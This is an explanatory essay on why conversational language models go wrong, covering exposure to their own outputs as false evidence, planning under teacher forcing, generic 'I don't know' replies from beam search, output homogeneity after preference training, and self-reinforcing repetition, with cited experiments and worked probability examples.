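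A small simulation shows how the distinction can matter over many turns. The model has to find the best of five slot-machine arms by imitating an expert who picks the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. If the model treats its own choices as the expert's, choosing an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other arm, by 6 (0.6 ÷ 0.1). If the arm then fails to pay out, the odds are divided by only 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25), so an unsuccessful try still doubles them. In one run of 20 rounds, the model chose the same wrong arm 19 times and won 5 times. It settled on the best arm in one run out of three, compared with all three when it treated its choices as interventions.

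To train a model this way, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching". As in other methods, an expert labels the situations the learner reaches, but here the expert has to know the hidden fact. Training scores the probability that the model gave to the expert's turn, but the conversation continues from the model's turn. Old transcripts can't show how that conversation would continue. Once the model departs from a recording, the rest no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the model's advice may come from a laptop with a different fault. More transcripts or a better model would not solve this problem, whereas exposure bias shrinks as the model's predictions of the expert improve.

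The problem arises only when a hidden fact influences both what the expert says and what happens afterwards. If the user has already pasted the log into the chat, the model makes the same prediction whether it observes the expert's advice or gives that advice itself. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains where observations are informative enough, but large where observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more. In their invented dialogue example, a fast-food assistant keeps going back to cheeseburgers after the customer has twice said that the menu is tacos. Real assistants also rely on their own earlier answers, though possibly for other reasons.

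### How much can a model infer from text?

This problem is less serious if a model can work out much of a speaker's knowledge and purpose from the words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and those intents concern things outside language.

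Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It learns to predict one islander's replies very accurately, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", which used to follow similar messages. But when she asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful advice. They add that the exchange lasts as long as it does because the islander assumes there is an intention behind the replies and makes sense of them herself.

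Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, takes a more optimistic view. People write to achieve something, so a model that predicts their text well has to infer something about them. Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of its writers believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Although the articles did not identify their writers, a small network trained to predict the text represented the type of writer internally. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type from that representation with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for the first type of writer, 89 percent of its output matched that type's beliefs.

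Andreas also draws on experiments with real text. In a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, the activity of a single unit predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, though the training data did not include star ratings. Setting that unit's activity high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. In another experiment, researchers asked language models questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Prefacing the questions with a description of a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 percent to 58 percent, and a preface full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 percent.

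These results show that text contains usable evidence of some intentions. They do not refute Bender and Koller's point about the world outside the text, since a network can represent that a reviewer liked a pair of trousers without being able to identify the trousers. Andreas also stresses that the experiments found representations of only narrow aspects of belief and intention.

A reviewer's attitude often shows in the opening sentence, early enough to help a model predict the rest of the review. In the help-desk conversation, the contents of the technician's log first appear in the advice, which is what the model has to produce. Even a very skilled model could not work them out from the earlier conversation.

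Andreas describes how a model settles on an author as it writes. It starts without any particular set of beliefs, and each word it samples narrows down who could be writing. This is the right behavior for an invented speaker. If a chatbot's character claims to be a lawyer, that becomes true of the character, and later answers should agree with it. Vinyals and Le's network failed to do this and claimed to be both a lawyer and a doctor. Ortega and colleagues allow that when a choice determines the hidden fact, it is correct to treat the choice as evidence. But a claim that the driver is faulty does not make it so. Likelihood training gives the model no signal to tell the two cases apart, because both appear in a transcript as earlier text.

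### Rare turns that decide the outcome

Even when the conversation contains everything a model needs, likelihood training may give little weight to the turn that matters most. The numbers that follow are invented to show the scale. Suppose people ask a clarifying question 10 percent of the time at some point in a conversation, and the model does so 2 percent of the time. The average cost is the KL divergence between the two:

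0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.02) + 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.98) = 0.161 − 0.077 = 0.084 nats

Spread over a 100-token reply, that is less than 0.001 nats per token. A barely noticeable improvement in predicting people's word choices could lower a model's loss by more than this.

This version treats asking as random. Suppose instead that one conversation in ten needs a question, that people ask in exactly those conversations, and that the model asks in only a fifth of them. The average extra loss rises to 0.161 nats per conversation, or only 0.0016 per token. With the success rates from the earlier laptop example, 80 percent after asking and 30 percent after guessing, the model would succeed in 40 percent of the conversations that needed a question, compared with 80 percent for people.

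Likelihood training penalises this mistake, and with enough data and capacity a model would correct it. But *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that maximum likelihood treats all tokens equally, although some matter much more to a model's performance. A reward for repairing the laptop would weight the same decision by the 50-point difference in success.

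### Learning to plan from a finished answer

The calculations about compounding errors assumed that training had produced a fairly accurate next-token predictor. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task where training fails to produce an accurate predictor, even though the chain rule guarantees that one exists.

The task is to find a route through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length run outwards from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the centre, and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the route. Suppose the links are 7→3, 5→2, 3→9 and 7→5, the centre is 7 and the goal is 2. The route is 7, 5, 2. The only choice is the step after 7, and the easiest way to make it is to work backwards from 2 to 5 to 7.

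Under teacher forcing, the model doesn't need to work backwards for any later step. When it predicts the 2, it has already received the correct 5, so it can look up the link that starts at 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to search only from the first step after the centre. This is hard, because a search with one wrong stage predicts that step no better than a guess.

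Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, including GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, on 200,000 such graphs. The models fitted the training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, which is right 1/d of the time with d arms. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. Training the models to write the route backwards, from the goal to the centre, greatly improved their accuracy. Hiding the true earlier nodes during training, so that the model had to predict the whole route at once, also worked on some of the easier graphs.

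A conversation can have the same structure. A technician who suspects a recent update asks whether the user has installed anything and, when the user says yes, tells them to remove it. Once the question and answer are in the history, the remedy is easy to predict, and a model can learn to give it without learning why the technician asked. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar conjecture about novels, which they did not test: a writer may need to plan a backstory before writing the conflict it later resolves.

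Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, rejects that wider conjecture as "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". Small changes made the route task learnable even with teacher forcing. One was to mask some of the true nodes during training, or replace them with random ones. The model then had to follow several links at once to predict some of the later nodes, which trained it on shorter versions of the full search. But masking worked less well as the graphs grew.

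Thankaraj and colleagues edited the training data and left the model and the training method almost unchanged. In half of the training examples, they copied a later stretch of the route to a point just before the difficult choice and put special markers around it, so the model learned to write down part of the route ahead before choosing an arm. At test time, it could either write the route as usual or write such a subgoal first. The table gives the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

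| Graph | Ordinary training | Edited data, usual output | Edited data, subgoal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 arms, length 5 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 arms, length 10 | 50% | 50% | 91% |

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved the graphs with 2 and 5 short arms after ordinary training, so the original failure also depends on the model. On short children's stories, the benefit came from having a goal to write towards. GPT-4, as the judge, chose the edited-data model's stories 77 percent of the time when the researchers gave that model a goal sentence and gave the ordinary model example prompts. Without a stated goal, GPT-4 chose them only 40 percent of the time.

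More recent models can search only slightly further ahead. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models for only the first step of the route, so the shortcut for later steps could not help. A tiny transformer trained from scratch learned to search up to three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven, though the researchers could test it only with examples in the prompt and with its written reasoning switched off. In earlier research, small transformers had managed at least 15 steps when their training mixed easy and hard graphs. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the search, because each of their own models trained on graphs of a single depth and learned only from correct final answers. When they trained models to write out the backward search, 20 training updates were enough for graphs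 that needed 20 steps.

Next-token training can therefore teach planning if the text shows the steps. Chat transcripts usually omit these steps, because technicians type their questions and advice but seldom explain why they chose them. Assistants that write out their reasoning before replying can get around the limit on hidden search if their training has taught them what to reason about.

### Planning within a reply

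Language models compute information that helps predict words beyond the next one. During training, an error on a later word also adjusts the computation at earlier words, because the later prediction uses that computation. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways this could happen. In pre-caching, the model computes information for later predictions even though it is useless for the next word. With breadcrumbs, the information that helps predict the next word also happens to help predict later ones.

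To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which errors in predicting later words could not change how the model processed earlier ones. Its loss was 3.40 nats per token, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary version and 5.33 for a version that could use only the current word. The model therefore got most of the benefit of earlier words without pre-caching, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports breadcrumbs. In Google's Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting words up to five places ahead than features that served the next word directly.

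Rhyme provides clearer evidence of planning. In 2025, Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets, including one whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, although the researchers had guessed that it wrote the line word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. When they inserted a different target word at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

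Other models may not rhyme in the same way. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning of rhymes in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its evidence is that adding a rhyme's typical activity to the network changed the output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied more than ten models from three families. They could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in all three families, but swapping that activity between runs changed the output substantially in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line. Reading a future word from a network's activity therefore doesn't show that the network is using it as a plan.

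*ParaScopes* (2025) looked for plans at paragraph breaks in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model's internal activity at a break carried about as much information about the next paragraph as that paragraph's first 5 to 10 tokens. The study found only weak evidence of a longer outline.

### Planning across turns

A plan for a conversation has to allow for another person's reply, which the model neither controls nor knows in advance. Pre-caching alone doesn't provide this kind of planning. A prediction error at turn 4 can improve what the model computes at turn 2, but because the transcript is fixed, the model can't learn from that error whether a different question at turn 2 would have led to a better conversation.

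*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) proposes a test of one skill that such planning needs. A model receives a user's question and an assistant's reply, then writes the user's next message. If the message responds sensibly to the reply, the model has learned something about how people react to what an assistant says. The paper cites research on groups of AI agents that developed models of their partners only when the training environment put enough pressure on them to do so. A good score would not show whether a model uses its expectation of the user's reaction when choosing its own reply. Kulikov and colleagues had to add that step outside the model, with a search over the partner's possible responses.

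Consistency over many turns is also weak evidence of a plan, because a model can become consistent by following its own earlier output. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well the internal activity of a Llama and a Qwen model predicted their later output in a task that asked for random samples. The predictions were much weaker for more distant tokens, but as the models' own output filled the context, the share of variation that internal activity explained rose to nearly 80 percent for Llama and almost 100 percent for Qwen. A help-desk model that keeps to its driver diagnosis for ten turns may likewise be following its first guess.

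The rhyme experiments avoided this ambiguity by changing the planned word before the model had written any of the line. A similar test for dialogue would change a model's internal representation of the remedy it might recommend two turns later, and check whether the model then asks the user a different question.

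## Why did models trained this way answer "I don't know"?

Early neural chatbots answered "I don't know" so often mainly because developers had them return the single most probable reply. A phrase that fits almost any message can be more probable than any one specific reply, even when specific replies are far more common in total. Noisy data and weak models made the problem worse. The researchers who first diagnosed the problem put too much of the blame on likelihood training. Today's assistants give very similar answers to open-ended requests, a related fault that does come from training.

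### The most probable replies

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 20 million pairs of film subtitle lines. They then used a beam search with 200 candidates to list the network's most probable replies to simple questions. The scores are average log-probabilities, so closer to zero means more probable. The researchers picked the lower-ranked examples by hand.

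| Message | Top reply | Score | A more specific reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. | −0.86 | I'm going home. | −1.09 |
| What is your name? | I don't know. | −0.91 | My name is Robert. | −1.55 |
| How old are you? | I don't know. | −0.79 | Twenty-five. | −1.64 |

The network could produce specific replies, but they ranked too low for the search to return them. The phrase "I don't know" appears in 0.45 percent of the subtitle lines, which Li and colleagues considered high for such varied text. The network used it far more often. Four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 percent of its output on film dialogue.

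A model can learn exactly how often people say "I don't know" and still overuse it if a search always picks the most probable reply. Suppose that after a certain message people say "I don't know" 4 percent of the time, and otherwise give one of 96 specific replies, each 1 percent of the time. If a model has learned these frequencies perfectly, the search returns "I don't know" every time, because each specific reply is less probable. Sampling from the same model returns a specific reply 96 percent of the time.

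Search also compares exact wordings, so the probability of an answer that people phrase in many ways is split among those wordings. In the list of replies to "What is your name?", "My name is John" and "My name's John" are separate entries, as are replies that give other names.

### Is the training data to blame?

Translation systems of the time used the same kind of network, the same likelihood training and similar search, yet they seldom produced sentences with little content. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, trained the same network design on dialogue and on translation. The dialogue model's replies to lines from films were on average 81 percent as long as the actual replies, while the translation model's German translations of English sentences were on average 99 percent as long as the human translations. Wei and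 colleagues suggested that the difference lies in the data. The correct translations of a sentence all mean much the same thing, but "What are you going to do?" has many good answers with different meanings.

To test this, they made the translation data more like dialogue by shuffling German sentences so that they no longer matched the English. The output was 98 percent of its normal length with a quarter of the pairs shuffled, 93 percent with three quarters shuffled, and 74 percent with all of them shuffled. It also used a narrower range of words.

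The experiment supports their explanation, though a fully shuffled data set differs from real dialogue, where the message still limits what people say. The effect also stayed small until almost all the pairs were mismatched. As the example above suggests, this may be because random German sentences are nearly all different, so a correct translation can remain the most probable single sentence even when most of the training pairs are wrong. In dialogue, there is often no specific reply that is more probable than the generic one. Subtitles also add mismatched pairs, because consecutive lines may come from different scenes. The amount of data may matter too, since Wei and colleagues had 5.8 million translation pairs but only 221,000 dialogue samples.

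Developers can also change the training data. *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019) describes a method that measures how much the recorded replies to each message vary and removes the most open-ended messages. It reports that this produced better dialogue models. But open-ended messages are a large part of ordinary conversation, so the filter partly avoids the problem by leaving out the cases that cause it.

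### Is the search to blame?

If the search causes the problem, a less thorough search should give better replies. Li and colleagues found that greedy decoding produced more varied replies than a beam of 200, and that these replies were also slightly closer to what people had written. In a later study by Kulikov and colleagues, widening the beam from 10 candidates to 100 lowered people's ratings.

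Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that people don't write the most probable text. They had GPT-2 continue passages from the web, then used the model's probabilities to measure how predictable its continuations and the human ones were. The human continuations had a perplexity of about 12, where lower means more predictable. Those from beam search, which looks for highly probable text, had a perplexity of about 1.5 and tended to repeat themselves.

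Sampling avoids this problem but sometimes picks unsuitable words, because models give a little probability to many of them. If 2 percent of the probability at each step goes to words that make no sense, about 18 percent of ten-word replies will contain at least one. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95 percent. This discards the long tail of unlikely words and keeps most of the variety.

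Li and colleagues had considered sampling and decided against it. In a footnote they argued that researchers should find a proper objective and optimise it exactly, rather than keep an inadequate one and add noise. But "objective" here covers both the quantity that training maximises and the rule that picks a reply afterwards. In the example with 96 specific replies, training works as it should, and only the rule for picking a reply goes wrong.

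### Penalising replies that fit everything

Li and colleagues' own remedy was to prefer replies that have more to do with the message. Mutual information measures this by comparing how often a message S and a reply T occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

log [p(S, T) ÷ (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T | S) − log p(T)

The first term on the right is the usual score. The second subtracts the log-probability of the reply when the message is unknown, which is high for a phrase that people use everywhere. The researchers added a weight λ to control the size of this penalty:

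score(T) = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

In the example, suppose people say "I don't know" equally often after any message, so its unconditional probability is also 0.04. Suppose each specific reply has an unconditional probability of 0.0001, since it suits few other messages. The scores are then

generic reply: log 0.04 − λ log 0.04 = −3.22 + 3.22λ

specific reply: log 0.01 − λ log 0.0001 = −4.61 + 9.21λ

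When λ is 0, the generic reply still scores higher. The two scores are equal when λ is about 0.23, and above that the search returns a specific reply.

Bayes' rule gives a second version. It lets us replace log p(T) with log p(T | S) + log p(S) − log p(S | T). The term log p(S) is the same for every reply, so we can drop it, which leaves

score(T) = (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

The new term measures how well someone could guess the message from the reply. "I don't know" gives no clue, so it doesn't make the message any more probable. A specific reply makes the message 100 times as probable, raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01.

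Neither version worked as it stood. Subtracting log p(T) penalises fluent phrases as well as common ones, so the search began to pick ungrammatical sentences. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply. The second version can only score complete replies, so they used ordinary beam search to make a long list of replies. They then re-ranked the list with the help of another network, which they had trained to predict messages from replies, but this could not promote a reply that beam search had left off the list.

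In both cases the researchers trained their networks by maximum likelihood and used mutual information only at decoding, because retraining for each value of λ would have taken too long. Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not test a different training objective. The improvement came from networks trained by maximum likelihood, the supposedly unsuitable objective, and these networks already gave some probability to better replies.

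Li and colleagues measured the improvement in two ways. BLEU, a score borrowed from translation, measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a reply shares with recorded human replies. The distinct-word score divides the number of different words in all the replies by the total number of words, and the distinct-pair score does the same for pairs of neighbouring words.

| Training data | Method | BLEU | Distinct words | Distinct pairs |
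|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Greedy decoding | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Twitter | Penalty on common replies | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | Re-ranking | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Subtitles | Beam search | 1.28 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Subtitles | Penalty on common replies | 1.74 | 0.018 | 0.066 |
| Subtitles | Re-ranking | 1.44 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

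Re-ranking helped less on subtitles, probably because most of the replies in the lists there were already dull. Human judges preferred re-ranking to beam search on a sample of 1,000 Twitter messages, by a small but statistically significant margin. However, Li and colleagues had told the judges to favour specific replies over generic ones, so the comparison partly measured what the method was designed to produce. The judges also preferred re-ranking to an older system based on phrase translation, even though the older system used about twice as many distinct words.

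A specific reply can also be wrong. When a Twitter user asked how long it took to learn a drill, beam search gave "I don't even know" and re-ranking gave "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which doesn't answer the question. The network has no name or age, so "My name is Robert" is made up, and "I don't know" is arguably more honest. Re-ranking by mutual information raises the score of replies that are tied to the message, whether or not they are true or useful. The method still became a common baseline and later a starting point for training with rewards.

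### Training a model to pass for a person

Two years later, the same lead author tried changing the training as well. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell recorded replies from generated ones. The generator writes replies, and its reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote them.

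Overused replies get little reward under this scheme. If people say "I don't know" 4 percent of the time and the generator always says it, a discriminator that sees equal numbers of human and generated replies should give the phrase only about a 4 percent chance of coming from a person (0.04 ÷ 1.04). The goal is still imitation, even though the method uses reinforcement learning, because the reward covers a single reply and measures its resemblance to human replies.

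Judges preferred the new system's reply on 62 percent of 200 messages and the older mutual-information system's reply on 18 percent. The reward was not enough by itself, because the generator broke down within hours without regular rounds of ordinary likelihood training. A separate evaluator could still tell the finished system's dialogue from human dialogue with about 90 percent accuracy.

Plain sampling from an ordinary model did much better on that last test, cutting the evaluator's accuracy to 63 percent. But some of the sampled replies were incoherent or irrelevant, and the evaluator also could not reliably distinguish them from randomly chosen human replies. Matching the variety of human replies is therefore much easier than matching their relevance.

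The researchers also found that dropping replies of fewer than five words from the training data clearly improved quality on its own. They saw no clear gain from adversarial training on translation, and suggested that it helps most where many different outputs are possible. That suggestion fits Wei and colleagues' account of why dialogue is harder than translation.

### Better prediction, better replies

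In experiments with Google's chatbot Meena, models that did better at likelihood training gave fewer generic replies. If that training were the cause of generic replies, they should have given more. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a network with 2.6 billion parameters trained to predict the next turn in public social media conversations. Raters marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the researchers averaged the two percentages. They included specificity because generic replies can often make sense. When a toy program answered "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement, its replies made sense 70 percent of the time.

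Across many versions of the model, those with lower perplexity had higher average scores, and differences in perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in scores.

In the earlier example, a network too weak to connect replies with messages could at best give each reply its overall frequency, which favours the generic reply over any specific one by 400 to 1 (0.04 to 0.0001). A perfect predictor would reduce this to 4 to 1. Better prediction therefore moves probability towards specific replies that suit the message, although a full search would still return the generic one.

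Meena sampled 20 replies and returned the most probable of them, instead of searching all possible replies. In the example, this method would return "I don't know" 56 percent of the time, because that is how often it would be among the 20 samples. A full search would return it every time. 56 percent is still far too often, but the real Meena had more context, and the more a conversation narrows down what people are likely to say next, the smaller the advantage a generic reply has over specific ones.

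Meena's results weaken the claim that the training objective caused generic replies, because a larger model trained on more data with the same objective gave specific replies when it sampled them. The results don't fully isolate the cause, since the versions that predicted better also differed in other ways, such as size. They also don't address the other half of Vinyals and Le's complaint, about the long-term goals of conversation, because raters judged replies one at a time and a high score does not show that a conversation achieved anything.

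### The same answer from every assistant

Current assistants rarely fall back on "I don't know", but they often give similar answers to the same open-ended request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and sampled 50 responses to each request from every model. They scored how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

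Jiang and colleagues sampled every response, so search can't be the cause this time. Sampling restored the variety in the example with 96 specific replies, but here the models' probabilities are themselves concentrated on a few answers.

It is less clear how narrow the answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the models in the original project and found that two responses to the same request can score as highly similar even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs like this had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61 percent of pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas,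 but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80 percent of 750 metaphors from 15 recent models, and in 90 percent of those from the 43 original models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that imitates them well should use the comparison often. Nobody has measured how often people use it when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human writers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

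### Does preference training cause the sameness?

One explanation is that the people who rate answers prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences favours conventional answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Verbalized Sampling*. They tested it on 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and measured how typical each response was by its probability under a base model, which has had only pretraining. Raters tended to call the more typical response more helpful.

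The argument uses the same formula as InstructGPT's reward training, in which a penalty with weight β keeps the new policy π close to the starting policy π₀. Suppose the reward is a reply's true usefulness r plus a bonus for typicality, α log π₀(y | x). The best policy is then

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Any bonus makes γ greater than 1, which increases the lead of the reply that was already most probable. Suppose that all the replies in the earlier example, one at 0.04 and 96 at 0.01, are equally useful. The most probable reply's share rises from 4 percent to 14 percent if α equals β, and to 73 percent if α is three times β. Preference training can therefore have much the same effect as searching for the most probable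 reply, even if the developer then samples. Raters are unlikely to find "I don't know" useful, which may be why the replies that this training favours are conventional answers and not empty ones.

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy that needs no training, which is to ask the model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes instead of one. This raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The probabilities may not be what helps, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did no better overall than asking for all possible answers at once. Schaeffer and colleagues tried simpler rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses they could classify, but the number of different ideas did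 not clearly increase.

Preference training is unlikely to be the whole cause, because much of the variety disappears before it begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

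| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Rewards for checkable answers | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety until preference training, although it started from the imitation-trained Think model, which complicates the comparison. Another set of models skipped imitation and preference training, trained directly on rewards, and kept 93 percent of their variety. Imitation can therefore reduce variety without preference training, since a model that closely imitates two narrow sources will be narrow too.

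Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) trace the sameness to pretraining. When they began a prompt to a base version of Llama 3.1 with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant might, 87 percent of its metaphors for time were rivers. They also fine-tuned the model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model still preferred the river and never used the sandwich. Teaching it the sandwich metaphor took five to seven copies of the example. Examples that matched an existing favourite had a much stronger effect. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings out and strengthens preferences the model already has, though they tested only five topics and used far fewer examples than developers use for real assistants.

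Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring models closer to the data whether they start with too much variety or too little. Together, these results suggest that pretraining largely determines which answers are most likely, while the later stages determine how much more likely they are than the others. Preference training also reduces variety, but in the Olmo models the imitation stage reduced it more.

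Losing some of this variety doesn't hurt users, because a base model's answers vary partly because some are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers on several tests, 83 percent of the narrowing remained on one test of following instructions, but only 38 percent remained on a programming test. In creative writing, both versions of Olmo lost 63 percent of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. Someone who asks for one story gets a better one, and would notice how alike the stories are only after reading many.

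## Why do they repeat and contradict themselves?

Conversational models repeat themselves because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, and a system that always picks the most probable word then cannot stop repeating it. They contradict themselves because their training text comes from many speakers with different lives and opinions, and likelihood training adds no extra penalty for a reply that conflicts with an earlier one. Larger models and better data have made both faults rarer, but neither has disappeared.

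### A phrase that raises its own probability

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition makes further repetition more likely. They gave a 750-million-parameter model, trained on Wikipedia articles, the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every word in each repetition. For example, they compared the second "oranges" in "I love oranges. I love oranges." with the first. After the sentence had appeared just once, more than 90 percent of its words became more probable. The average probability then rose with almost every repetition until it reached a ceiling. It rose fastest for sentences that were already probable, the kind that greedy decoding and beam search produce.

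How much harm this does depends on the decoding procedure. Suppose a ten-word sentence has just appeared, and each of its words has a 0.6 probability of coming up again in the same order. Greedy decoding repeats the whole sentence, because repeating is the most likely choice at every word. Sampling repeats it only 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰). But if the loop has pushed the probability of each word up to 0.99, sampling repeats the sentence 90 percent of the time.

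Sentences are very rarely repeated back to back in the Wikipedia articles, at a rate of about 0.02 percent, so it is odd that a model trained on them predicts such repetition. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy as a shortcut. Names and set phrases recur in ordinary text, and copying them is usually correct.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, showed that a few repetitive training examples can be enough to make a model repeat itself. They trained small models on a version of Bachmann and Nagarajan's route-finding task in which the examples sometimes went back to the start. When one training example in a thousand did nothing but go back and forth, the models behaved normally at first, but once a model had gone back several times, the probability of doing so again climbed towards 1. Without those examples, that probability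 stayed roughly constant.

Bayes' rule shows that even a perfect predictor would do this. Suppose one example in a thousand is a looping example, which always goes back at the difficult choice, while ordinary examples go back three times in ten. After six returns in a row, the odds that this is a looping example are 0.001 to 0.999 × 0.3⁶, which is a probability of about 58 percent. The probability of a seventh return is then about 70 percent, and after eight returns the probability of a ninth is 96 percent. The model has again treated its own choices as evidence, as in Ortega and colleagues' example of the two boxes.

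Size alone does not remove the effect. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found it in every Meta OPT model tested, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. It also occurs in recent speech models that listen and talk at the same time. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up. The more often they inserted it, the more often both models tested said it over the next 20 seconds.

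### Lowering the probability of unwanted words

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the likelihood objective itself for repetition and added a second term to it:

loss = −log p(correct word) − α Σ log [1 − p(c)]

The first term is the ordinary loss, which falls as the correct word becomes more probable. The second is a sum over a list of unwanted words c, weighted by α. Each unwanted word adds almost nothing to the sum when it is improbable, 0.69 when its probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.99. To discourage repetition, Welleck and colleagues put every word that had already appeared in the text on the list, except the correct next word.

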